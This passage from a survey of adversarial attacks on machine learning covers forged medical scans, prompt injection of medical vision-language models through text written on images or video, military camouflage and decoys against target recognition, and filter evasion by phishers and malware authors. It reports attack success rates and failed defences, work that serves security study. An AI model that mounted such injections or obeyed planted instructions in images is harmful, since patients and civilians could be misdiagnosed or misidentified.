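A radiologist who looks at a scan with imperceptible changes will probably disagree with the software, because the disease is still visible. Two studies therefore changed the anatomy shown in the scan so that it might deceive the radiologist too. Both used generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images while another learns to detect them, until the fakes become convincing.

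Mirsky and colleagues added lung tumours to three-dimensional CT scans of healthy people and removed them from scans of people with cancer. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing that any had been altered. They spent about ten minutes on each scan. The team had added tumours to 30 of the scans, removed them from another 30 and left 20 unaltered, half of which showed cancer.

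The radiologists made one error in 60 readings of the genuine scans. The attack succeeded 99.2% of the time for added tumours and 95.8% for removed ones. The radiologists agreed that a third of the added tumours called for immediate surgery or a biopsy. One of them noticed some noise where a tumour had been removed, but nobody reported anything else odd.

The team then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, five of each kind. According to the paper's results section, the attack still succeeded for 70% of added tumours and 90% of removed ones. The introduction gives 60% and 87%, perhaps because those figures are per patient rather than per tumour. The warning helped a good deal with additions but very little with removals. The radiologists could inspect an added tumour, and one learned to recognise a pattern in several of them, whereas a removed tumour left only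 what looked like healthy lung. The warned radiologists correctly identified a removal in 2 of 30 judgements and suspected one in 5 of 23 unaltered places.

Detection depended on the quality of the forgery. When the team automatically pasted in tumours copied from other patients' scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

A detector that had won a $1 million lung cancer competition did no better than the radiologists. According to the paper's results for individual patients, it found cancer in 4 of the 30 scans from which the team had tried to remove all the cancer, although the paper's text describes it as completely fooled. Such software offers little protection as a second opinion because it looks for the same evidence as the radiologist, which the attacker has changed.

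In the second study, *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (2021), Zhou, Zuley and colleagues trained a breast cancer detector on mammograms from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, then altered the test images to add or remove signs of cancer. The detector had classified 363 of the original images correctly, and the alterations changed its answer on 251 of them (69.1%). Removing signs of cancer worked on 42 of 44 images, and adding them worked on 209 of 319. The detector was mediocre even on unaltered images, where it recognised only 44 of 74 cancers.

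Five breast imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them fake, was real. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a real image, its altered version and the difference between the two, and judged 440 new images. The table shows the effect of this training.

| Reader's experience | Fakes identified, before → after | Real images recognised, before → after |
|---|---|---|
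| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% |

Zhou and colleagues count two readers, with 13 and 12 years of experience, as having improved at finding fakes, but only the one with 12 years clearly learned to tell fake images from real ones. That reader found 16 percentage points more of the fakes and recognised only 3 points fewer of the real images. The reader with 13 years found 14 points more of the fakes but recognised 16 points fewer of the real images, much as a fingerprint scanner with a stricter threshold rejects more fake prints and more genuine ones. The least experienced reader ended up worse than chance, doubting real images more often than fake ones.

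The readers in the test had far more warning than a working radiologist gets, because half the images were fake and they knew to look for fakes. But they saw the images at reduced resolution and without the patient's history or earlier mammograms, which might have exposed a tumour that appeared suddenly. Even the best reader would raise too many false alarms to screen every image in a clinic. If one mammogram in 10,000 were fake, that reader would question about 500 real ones for each fake.

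### Instructions hidden in the picture

Vision-language models are vulnerable to a simpler attack called prompt injection. Someone adds an instruction to the model's input that conflicts with the user's request, for instance by writing it on the image. A model that describes scans has this weakness, just as a roadside poster might mislead a car that reads text.

Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested prompt injection on four commercial models with images of 18 patients' cancers, including CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, endoscopy, skin photographs and pathology slides. They asked each model to describe the image, and made 594 attempts to get the models to overlook the cancer by adding an instruction to the typed text, the image or an image shown just before it. The table gives the share of cancers that each model missed.

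| Model | Missed without attack | Missed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Writing the instruction in tiny or faint letters, which a doctor could easily overlook, worked about as well as large clear letters on GPT-4o and Reka Core. Faint letters were much less effective on the two Claude models. The team also tried two defences: telling the models to behave ethically, and having a second copy of the model check the first one's answer for malicious content. Only the ethical instruction helped, and only with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where it cut the attack's success rate from 64.8% to 27.8%. Because every image showed a cancer, the team could not test whether an instruction would make a model report disease in a healthy patient.

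In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 clips of surgical video and asked questions such as whether a needle was visible or a vessel was bleeding. They added false text to a few early frames or to the whole clip.

| Model | Accuracy, no attack | Text in early frames | Text throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
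| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% |

The newer Gemini model resisted better than the older one, and sometimes output a warning that the text did not match the video. Longer attacks were more effective, as they are against a car's object tracker. On ten clips without bleeding, text claiming that there was bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering helped Qwen in the bleeding test but made o4-mini-high worse. With ten clips per condition, small differences between models may be due to chance, but the fall in accuracy under sustained attack is too large for that. All four models now have successors, for which the results may not hold.

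Text-only systems have the same problem. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations between patients and large language models. Injected instructions led the models to make unsafe recommendations in 94.4% of trials.

### Cross-checks that fail together

Developers now build medical agents that combine a vision-language model with other tools, partly in the hope that one component will catch another's mistakes. Paul, Shovo and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled or Independent?*, tested this idea on an agent that decides whether a skin lesion is cancer. One component searches a collection of diagnosed cases for the most similar pictures and takes the majority answer. The other, a small open vision-language model, gives its own answer based on the image and the retrieved cases. The agent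 raises an alarm if the two answers disagree.

The team wrote a faint false diagnosis on the lesion in each of 344 test images. When the agent cropped the image to the lesion before searching, both parts were wrong in 55% of all cases, or 71% of the cases with at least one error. There were only two possible answers, so two wrong parts always agreed, and the alarm could sound in only the other 29% of cases with an error. When the agent searched with the whole image, both parts were wrong in 35% of cases, and the alarm caught 57% of the cases with an error.

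The size of the text explains the difference. In an example image, shrinking the whole photograph left the letters 2.6 pixels high, too small for the search tool to read, while cropping it first left them 9.1 pixels high. Neutral text of the same size and contrast did not push the search towards a particular diagnosis, so the meaning of the words mattered as well as their presence. Paul and colleagues tested only small models, and the exact percentages will differ for others. But whatever the model, a cross-check between two components is weak when both read the same corrupted image.

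Invisible perturbations also work against newer models. In *When Background Matters*, Ghosh, Baidya and colleagues (2026) computed perturbations on four open versions of CLIP, confined them to parts of the scan without diagnostic content, and submitted the altered scans to models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An AI judge scored each attack from 0 to 1 for how far it produced a wrong but plausible diagnosis. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the new method scored about 0.47, compared with 0.33 to 0.41 for three older methods. Those three scored between 0.37 and 0.40 on GPT-5. These scores do not measure the share of patients misdiagnosed, so they cannot be compared with the accuracy figures for the 2018 detectors. The perturbation was as large as 16 levels out of 255, and reducing it to 4 lowered the new method's score on Gemini to 0.33. An attacker without access to the model still needs a much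 larger change than the single level that was enough for Ma and colleagues.

### Has anyone attacked a real diagnosis?

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in March 2019 that computed attacks had not yet appeared in health care, although cruder manipulation of billing was common. The experiments published between then and October 2026 are simulations or mock attacks, and none documents a real attack on a patient's diagnosis.

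In a security test, Mirsky and colleagues covertly connected a device to a CT scanner in a working hospital, then intercepted and altered scans on its network. The hospital did not encrypt the scans in transit. Its software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that encryption was "not common practice". The test showed that an outsider could reach the images, something most studies of medical attacks only assume.

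The lack of known cases is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a crime that is easy to notice, because a tumour missed due to an attack looks like an ordinary error. A hospital that suspects tampering needs an untouched original for comparison. Scanners can attach a digital signature that would expose later changes, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen a hospital imaging system use one. A signature would also not reveal a patterned sticker on the camera's lens or a carefully chosen angle, because both change the picture before the device records it.

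## Military target recognition

The motive for evasion attacks is rare in medicine but constant in war, where each side wants to fool the software that looks for its vehicles. Armed forces use such software because their sensors record more images than analysts can review. The software searches the images first and passes what it flags to a person or, in some recent weapons, directly to the guidance system.

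### Hiding and decoys

An army can try to make target recognition software miss a real target or detect a false one. Camouflage and dummy tanks served these purposes long before computers, but automation changes how both work.

Camouflage has to deceive a person if analysts watch all the footage. But if they look only at what the software flags, they won't see a vehicle that it misses, even one they would have recognised at once. The disguise can then be conspicuous to people, as the stickers on the stop sign were.

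Decoys can defeat the system even when the software finds the real targets, because they use up the analysts' time. In an invented example, analysts can check 200 flagged objects a day. The software finds 18 of 20 real vehicles and raises 82 false alarms, so the analysts can check all 100 flagged objects. The other side then puts out decoys, and the software flags 200 of them. The analysts now have 300 objects to check, and if they pick 200 at random, they will reach only 12 of the 18 real vehicles on average. A stricter threshold would shorten the queue, but the software would also miss more real vehicles.

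However, analysts can use each decoy they identify as an example for retraining the software, as Zhang and colleagues point out in their RAND study. They get no such example from a vehicle that stays hidden.

### A Jeep under a drone

The RAND team that tested what an attacker needs to know, as described earlier, also tried to hide a real vehicle. In the scenario in their 2022 report, the US military searches for one valuable object using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. Software combines the results, and people review every positive detection.

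For the camera test, the team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a remote property with open desert and dense foliage while a professional photographer filmed it with a drone from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The team computed patches with full knowledge of three object detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images. They attached printed patches to the Jeep and laid others along its route.

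When the team digitally added the patches to the images the detectors had been trained on, detection fell to nearly zero on all three. On the real Jeep, the patches disturbed the detectors only when the drone was below about 100 feet (30 metres). Above that height, the camera could no longer record the patterns clearly.

Even at 100 feet, the patches did not hide the Jeep from the detectors. In the sample images, two of the detectors marked it as two objects instead of one, but an analyst who looked at either object would still see a Jeep. The team describes the flights in words and pictures and gives no detection rates, so the size of the effect at low heights is unclear. The detectors were also working in unfamiliar conditions. None had a category for Jeeps, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a patch, although all three found it in most frames.

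Zhang and colleagues conclude that hiding a target from a surveillance aircraft at 25,000 feet and about 250 kilometres away would plausibly take a patch at least as large as a football field, which would suit only a target that doesn't move. But the number of pixels that record the patch matters more than the distance. With ten times the magnification, a camera records a vehicle at 1,000 feet with as many pixels as it otherwise would at 100 feet. The stronger evidence for their conclusion is that the detectors could still find the Jeep at heights where the patches no longer worked, apparently because a computed pattern needs finer detail to work than a detector needs to find a vehicle.

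### One frame in a hundred

A moving vehicle has to stay hidden in frame after frame. Zhang and colleagues assume a patch that works in 99% of frames, far better than theirs did, and a camera that records 30 frames a second. The detector would then find the vehicle in one frame out of 100 on average, or about once every 3.3 seconds. They think a good algorithm could track the vehicle from these detections. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would travel about 46 metres between detections.

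The estimate assumes that errors in different frames are independent, an assumption the report mentions only in a note. In practice, errors tend to cluster, as they do when a car approaches a sign. If all 30 frames in each second gave the same result, the detector would find the vehicle for one second in every 100, and the vehicle would travel almost 1.4 kilometres between sightings.

An isolated detection is also easy to mistake for a false alarm. If the errors were independent and the tracker required two consecutive detections, it would need about 10,100 frames on average, or more than five and a half minutes. The 3.3-second figure is therefore optimistic for the searching side. However, the 99% patch is hypothetical, and nothing in the field test came close to it.

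### Bright spots on radar

Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes collected along the sensor's flight path into an image. It works at night and through vegetation, but people need special training to read the images, so automating the task is attractive. Printed colours do not affect the image, so an opponent who wants to disturb it has to change the radar energy that returns to the sensor.

Zhang and colleagues simulated this with corner reflectors, which return a strong echo and show up as bright spots. They trained a detector to locate and identify ten types of military vehicle in images made by pasting radar pictures of vehicles into larger scenes. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, which measures how well it both locates and identifies the vehicles.

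| Test images | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 57% |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57% |
| Reflector on each vehicle | 32% |
| Reflector on each vehicle, after retraining | 56% |

The recovery after retraining is less impressive than it looks because the test used the same kind of simulated reflector as the training. Fingerprint detectors also did well on fakes made from materials they had seen in training. The team did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could obscure a whole scene.

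Their better argument against the tactic is that bright spots attract attention. Simple software can find the spots without machine learning, and the searching side can then send a camera to look. Radar transmitters that insert false information into the image might fool people as well as software, so an opponent who had them would have no reason to use a perturbation that fools only software.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that target recognition software does not seem to give radar any new weakness that an opponent would exploit in the field. They base this on one simulated reflector, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Other researchers had already fooled radar classifiers with digital perturbations, but not with physical ones.

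### Disguised voices

For intercepted communications, the team tested an attack that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2018. It adds faint noise to a recording so that transcription software writes down a sentence the attacker chose. RAND's version made the software transcribe "we plan on retreating" as "continue forward", though a listener could hear no difference in the recording.

The team then compared this attack with three crude ways of degrading a recording. They used Mandarin recordings of 100 people and software that identifies the speaker.

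| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The table shows how well the attack transfers to a system it was not made for, although Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that a computed attack is less effective than traditional methods, even for an attacker who knows everything. The attack was designed to fool transcription software, and they confirmed that it could succeed every time against that software. The table reports its effect on speaker identification, a different task.

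The attack also failed when the team sent recordings over a radio link, but the transcription software could not handle the static even in unaltered recordings. A newer attack, FAKEBOB, needs no knowledge of the model and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests. Researchers generally run such tests in quiet rooms with the loudspeaker next to the microphone, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attacks on audio may be approaching practical use.

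### How far RAND's conclusion reaches

The report's main finding is that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. The evidence is strongest for printed patches on a moving vehicle filmed from high up, and much weaker for radar and speech.

The team left out decoys, partly because time was limited and partly because the sponsor preferred it. They also tested few models and warn that the numbers will differ for others. They assume that people review detections, which protects against false targets but not missed ones. They expect a combination of sensors to defeat most attacks, but in their own case study, a fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018, two of three kinds of sensor failed to recognise the same pedestrian.

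Zhang and colleagues compare the problem to the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when the Allies and the Axis kept finding ways to defeat each other's radio and radar. They conclude that it matters how quickly a military notices that the enemy has defeated a device, withdraws it and replaces it. For AI, they estimate that developing a countermeasure would take days to weeks and installing new software would take hours. They give no figure for noticing the attack, because that depends on luck, spot checks or statistical alerts.

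Decoys are a poor comparison for attacks that hide a vehicle from a detector. A force that attacks a decoy may discover the mistake from the wreckage, but a detector that misses a vehicle gives no sign of the error.

Other authors think armed forces have underestimated this weakness. Alhajjar (2022), of the US Military Academy at West Point, argues in *Adversarial Machine Learning: A Threat to NATO Missions* that military opponents have the time, energy and ability to develop such attacks. Armies want to send autonomous machines into enemy-held areas because these are the most dangerous places for soldiers, but the enemy also has the most control there over what the sensors record. Alhajjar gives the example of an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones. Shaza Arif, in *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), published by the Australian defence website The Forge, adds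 the risks of misdirected strikes and unintended escalation between states.

Neither author reports an experiment, and most of their examples are laboratory results of the kind whose relevance RAND questions. But RAND's finding about hiding does not contradict them, because the worst outcomes they describe, such as firing on one's own side, come from false identifications rather than missed targets.

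### GARD and SABER

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has run two programmes on the problem. It launched the first, Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), because existing defences protected only against the specific attacks their designers had in mind (DARPA, 2019). According to DARPA's *GARD* page, its researchers released a platform for repeatable tests, a toolbox of attacks and defences, a set of images showing physical patches in real scenes, and simple sample defences for practice.

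DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that GARD was due to finish in fiscal 2024 and that DARPA had transferred some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. At the time, DARPA official Matt Turek gave the hypothetical example of a sticker that could make software mistake a tank for a school bus.

GARD's tools help researchers compare defences in controlled conditions, but they do not show how vulnerable a particular weapon is in the field. The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to assess that vulnerability. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month plan to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy, and have it attack autonomous ground and air systems in realistic exercises.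 Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop techniques and tools.

SABER covers software that classifies its inputs, and it excludes language models, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). SABER's red teams may also tamper with the equipment that runs a model, a threat that RAND excluded.

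DARPA's *SABER* page states that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown". DARPA gives this uncertainty as its reason for the programme, and it qualifies both RAND's reassurance and the warnings.

### Drones that fly close

Many of the drones now flying in Ukraine do not fit RAND's scenario of a distant surveillance aircraft. RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) describes the Hornet, an American attack drone that reportedly costs $6,000. Its software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies into it. As it approaches, the drone passes through the distances at which RAND's patches had some effect.

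At an assumed speed of 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 100 feet to its target in about 1.1 seconds. By then the software has already detected the target and the operator has chosen it. A pattern that the camera can record only at close range might disturb the final approach, but it could not prevent the detection. A drone that always searches from below 100 feet would be more vulnerable to such a pattern. Even at that height, the detectors in RAND's sample images marked the Jeep incorrectly but did not miss it.

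Zhang and colleagues advise the military to protect its models' parameters and training data, but small attack drones carry their software into enemy territory, where the enemy may recover it. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted object-recognition software in a drone's wreckage and could read the code. If they could also copy the trained model, they would have what they need for a white-box attack.

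Some of these weapons also operate without the human review that RAND assumed. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report in which a Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed a one-off test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and they killed two Russian soldiers.

### Stripes, tyres and dummies

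Since late May 2026, Russian military trucks have appeared with bold black-and-white stripes, like the "dazzle" paint on ships in the First World War. Russian bloggers say the stripes are meant to confuse drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the software was trained on. This doesn't require calculating gradients, and nothing in the reports suggests that anyone optimized the stripes against a model.

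Humphreys expects any one design to work only briefly, until the other side retrains its software on thousands of pictures of painted trucks. The pattern can then change, and a truck with swirls instead of stripes has already appeared. In the same way, the disguises Petrelli and colleagues tested against face recognition lost much of their effect within a year.

The stripes have not been shown to work. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), a reprint of a France 24 article, quotes a Russian blogger who doubts that they will affect modern algorithms. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, notes in the same article that paint offers little protection from a drone that relies mainly on a thermal camera. The reports do not compare how often drones find striped trucks and plain ones.

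The evidence about the tyres Russia placed on its bombers' wings is slightly better. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane with tyres on its wings. Moore was well placed to know, but the quoted remarks include no figures and no example of a weapon that missed.

Decoys have a clearer effect, at least on the defender's budget. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes unarmed Russian drones that look like armed ones on radar. They reportedly make up half of some swarms and cost less than $10,000 each, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A defender who fires a $500,000 missile at a decoy spends more than 50 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine has responded with interceptor drones that cost about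 $2,500 each.

None of this shows that the decoys fool a trained detector, since a convincing radar echo may also fool a human operator. Maurin, who founded a company that makes decoys, has a commercial interest in the idea but acknowledges that the decoys' effect on automated classifiers is a proposal and "not an observed result".

The same uncertainty applies to dummies on the ground. In November 2026, УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ* (2026) reported that Russian forces were putting mannequins in false firing positions to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision. It does not report that the mannequins succeeded. In December, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance (Video)* described dummy weapons placed in plain view near well-concealed real ones to mislead human drone operators.

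### False targets and civilians

Detecting a false target may harm civilians, whereas missing a truck harms the side that was looking for it. RAND did not study false detections, so its finding is of little use in judging the danger to civilians.

Ukraine's drones attack trucks on roads that civilians also use. Marijan warns that software retrained too aggressively on a camouflage pattern might flag a logo on a civilian vehicle or something printed on a building. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy told RFE/RL that software trained on military buses must not generalize to school buses.

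Disguising military trucks could endanger civilian drivers. Suppose that 1,000 civilian vehicles and 20 military trucks use a road. A detector that recognises 90% of the trucks and wrongly flags 0.5% of the civilian vehicles will flag 18 trucks and 5 civilian vehicles. New paint on the trucks then cuts the number it recognises to 10. Retraining the detector brings the number back to 18, but if it also raises the false alarm rate to 2%, the detector will flag 20 civilian vehicles along with the 18 trucks.

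Those drivers then depend on whoever checks the detections. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed defence technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises drone strikes. But the Hornet's design could let one operator oversee several drones at once, which would leave less time for each decision. Arif points out that armies want the software for its speed, which human review reduces.

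A recent strike shows what can happen without such a check. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that a Russian drone guided entirely by an experimental AI system killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. The victims were a 19-year-old student and two men, aged 41 and 48. According to The Insider, the drone's software had reportedly been trained to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached its target. Nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone had deceived the software.

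## What attackers have done outside the laboratory

Reports from the war in Ukraine describe many disguises but rarely establish whether any of them fooled a detector. Online crime leaves better evidence, because spammers, phishers and malware authors face automatic filters every day and some companies keep the logs.

Attackers routinely evade these filters. Early spammers misspelled words and sent their messages as pictures, and many others have since used similar methods. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes pirates who stream pay-per-view boxing and crop the picture, or film a television screen, so that copyright software does not match it with the original. Their viewers tolerate the worse picture. Malware authors encrypt the harmful part of a program and vary the code that unlocks it, so that each copy looks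 different. None of these attackers has to keep the changes too small for people to see.

### A hundred phishing pages

A phishing page imitates the website of a bank or other company to steal passwords. To learn how phishers evade detection, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues went through the July 2022 logs of a commercial detector that examines screenshots of web pages (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2022). The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages that month and could not confidently classify 9,174 of them, which went to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these, stopping when they had found 100 that somebody might have altered to confuse the detector. The other pages they reviewed were just unlike the training data, for instance because they showed a new logo.

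The tricks on the 100 pages were crude, and nothing suggested that anyone had calculated a gradient to produce them. Phishers restyled the company's name on 25 pages, blurred its logo on 23, cropped the picture on 20 and left the name out of 16. Some pages misspelled words related to logging in, such as "Passwrd". Many pages combined several tricks. Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

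The study is good evidence that phishers use simple tricks with some success, but weaker evidence that they never use computed perturbations. Phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as harmless never reached the analysts, and Biggio and colleagues expect a capable attacker to aim for that kind of error. The study's researchers also selected the 100 pages by eye, so they could have overlooked a faint perturbation. They acknowledge that only the attacker could say for certain how a page was made.

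The logs do not show how often evasion succeeds. The 100 pages were about 2% of the reviewed pages that the detector was uncertain about, and nobody counted the phishing pages that it let through with high confidence.

Later papers on network intrusion detection repeat that no real attacker is known to have used gradients. Two of them, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) and *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), cite Apruzzese and colleagues' work for this, so they are not independent evidence. The 2026 paper's explanation is that outsiders usually cannot query an intrusion detector or see its gradients, and that an attacker cannot change each feature of network traffic freely because the features depend on one another.

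### Malware has to keep running

A photograph remains recognizable after small changes to its pixels, but a program may stop working if a single byte changes. On most PCs, the byte 116 can make the processor jump to another part of the program if two values are equal, while 117 can make it jump if they differ. Adding 1 to that byte, a change nobody would notice in a pixel's brightness, can therefore reverse a decision the program makes.

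Many malware detectors work with features extracted from a file, such as which system functions it uses. An attacker can calculate which changes to the features would lower the detector's score, but then has to build a working file that has those features. According to *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a study of Windows malware, attackers can use gradients, which show these changes, only if they can build such a file. For example, the gradient may show that the score would be lower if the program never contacted the internet. Malware that steals passwords has to send them somewhere, so its author cannot make that change. Cavallaro (2023) points out that this gap between programs and their features makes both attacks and defences harder to design, but also leaves room for manipulation.

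The easiest solution is to add material that has no effect when the program runs. In July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber showed that it could make Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network, classify a malicious file as harmless by adding certain strings of text to it. This resembles the spammers' trick of adding innocent words, although the Cylance model was far more complex than the early spam filters.

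Skylight reported that its bypass of Cylance's antimalware worked for all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and for close to 90% of a larger sample of 384, according to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. Cylance found a 50% success rate in its own tests, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Cylance released a patch three days after learning of the flaw. CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the particular strings used in the bypass but thought that the remaining features almost certainly still allowed similar attacks.

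Skylight's researchers needed skill to analyse the product and find the strings, but anyone could then have used the strings without rewriting the malware. Many unskilled attackers can therefore use what one expert discovers.

Gradients can speed up the search for changes that evade detection, but an attacker can do without them. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025), researchers used the gradient to choose promising positions and values in a file, then tested many candidates. They suggest that a real attacker might choose the candidates at random and keep the best.

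### Computed, guessed or generated

The research organisation MITRE maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It contained 33 case studies in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). Some describe crimes, and others describe tests by red teams. The table sorts seven ATLAS cases and the phishing pages by method.

| Target | Method | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure service | Perturbation computed on the target model | Red team |
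| Commercial face identification service | Perturbation computed and presented physically | MITRE's red team |
| Kaspersky's malware detector | Perturbation computed on a surrogate | Kaspersky's researchers |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Perturbation computed on a surrogate | Researchers at Silent Break Security |
| Cylance's antivirus product | Strings found by analysing the product | Researchers at Skylight Cyber |
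| Commercial phishing detector | Blurring, cropping and misspelling | Criminals |
| Chinese tax system's face check | Generated images | Criminals |
| Remote identity check | Face swap | Red team of the biometrics company iProov |

Researchers carried out all four computed attacks, while the criminals used simple tricks or generated media. The two men who broke into shopping accounts in Hangzhou, a separate case from the tax fraud in the table, also used generated media. The computed attacks still matter because they worked on commercial systems, whereas most laboratory attacks target models that the researchers trained themselves.

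But the researchers had advantages that a criminal might lack. The red team that attacked Azure already had the target model and its data, according to PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, a copy of the ATLAS record. Proofpoint's filter wrote its scores into the headers of the emails it scanned. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) explain in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that the researchers sent the filter many emails, collected the scores and used them to train a surrogate model. PromptRiskDB reports that Kaspersky's team used a surrogate to attack the company's own detector and got most of the altered files past it.

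In 2018 two fraudsters used a deepfake app to turn high-definition photographs into lifelike images. They fed these to the face check through a modified phone that bypassed the camera, and used the false identities for a shell company that issued fake tax invoices. Kevin Eykholt, who led the stop-sign experiment, has since criticized how researchers evaluate evasion attacks, and his team describes the tax fraud as closer to brute force than to a computed attack. In the similar iProov case, the company's red team carried out the attack in a test environment, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

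MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) also rates the evidence for each technique. The lowest rating, "Feasible", means that the technique has worked in a research setting. In the July 2026 data, acquiring public models and data has a higher rating, "Realized". This is only one step that an attacker might take, so the rating does not mean that a criminal has gone on to compute a perturbation.

### Why there are so few records

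In August 2022 Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports. The term "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The low numbers could mean that these attacks are rare, or that people seldom notice and report them.

A fooled detector raises no alarm. The victim of a malware infection may discover the damage later, but an investigator who finds the malicious file still has to work out whether the detector missed it because of an ordinary error, a lucky guess by the attacker or a computed perturbation. Researchers know exactly how their own attacks worked and want to publish them. Computed attacks therefore probably make up a larger share of the evasions in ATLAS than of evasions overall, although ATLAS may also omit computed attacks by criminals nobody caught.

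### The case for knocking over the sign

Gilmer and colleagues argue that much of the research on small perturbations has little to do with security. In the papers they reviewed, the attacker usually starts from a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They found no convincing example of a real product or service where an attacker would have to make an undetectable change.

Attackers usually have easier options. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from any angle and in any light. An impostor at a guarded entrance would prefer a good mask to patterned glasses that fool only the software, because the mask might also fool the guard. If a driver alters a number plate so that a camera misreads it, the only result may be that a person checks the photograph. Zhang and colleagues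 reasoned similarly about military targets when they compared computed attacks with older methods.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes may not stop a crude one. They tested a network that Mądry's group had trained to resist small perturbations of handwritten digits. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, leaving it readable to people. The attacker typically found an error within six queries, without access to the model's parameters or training data.

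Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with the others about how to judge a defence. The others held that a defence makes a system less secure if it causes more errors on ordinary inputs, since an attacker can exploit those errors too. Goodfellow replied that it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error, repeat it and transfer it to other models. The Cylance strings support both positions. They were nothing like an invisible perturbation, and they were dangerous because the same strings worked on most files.

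### Ballots that look blank

Mahmood, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) concede in *Beyond stop signs* that the best-known demonstrations of evasion are largely academic, but argue that these examples have made it too easy to dismiss evasion as having little practical consequence.

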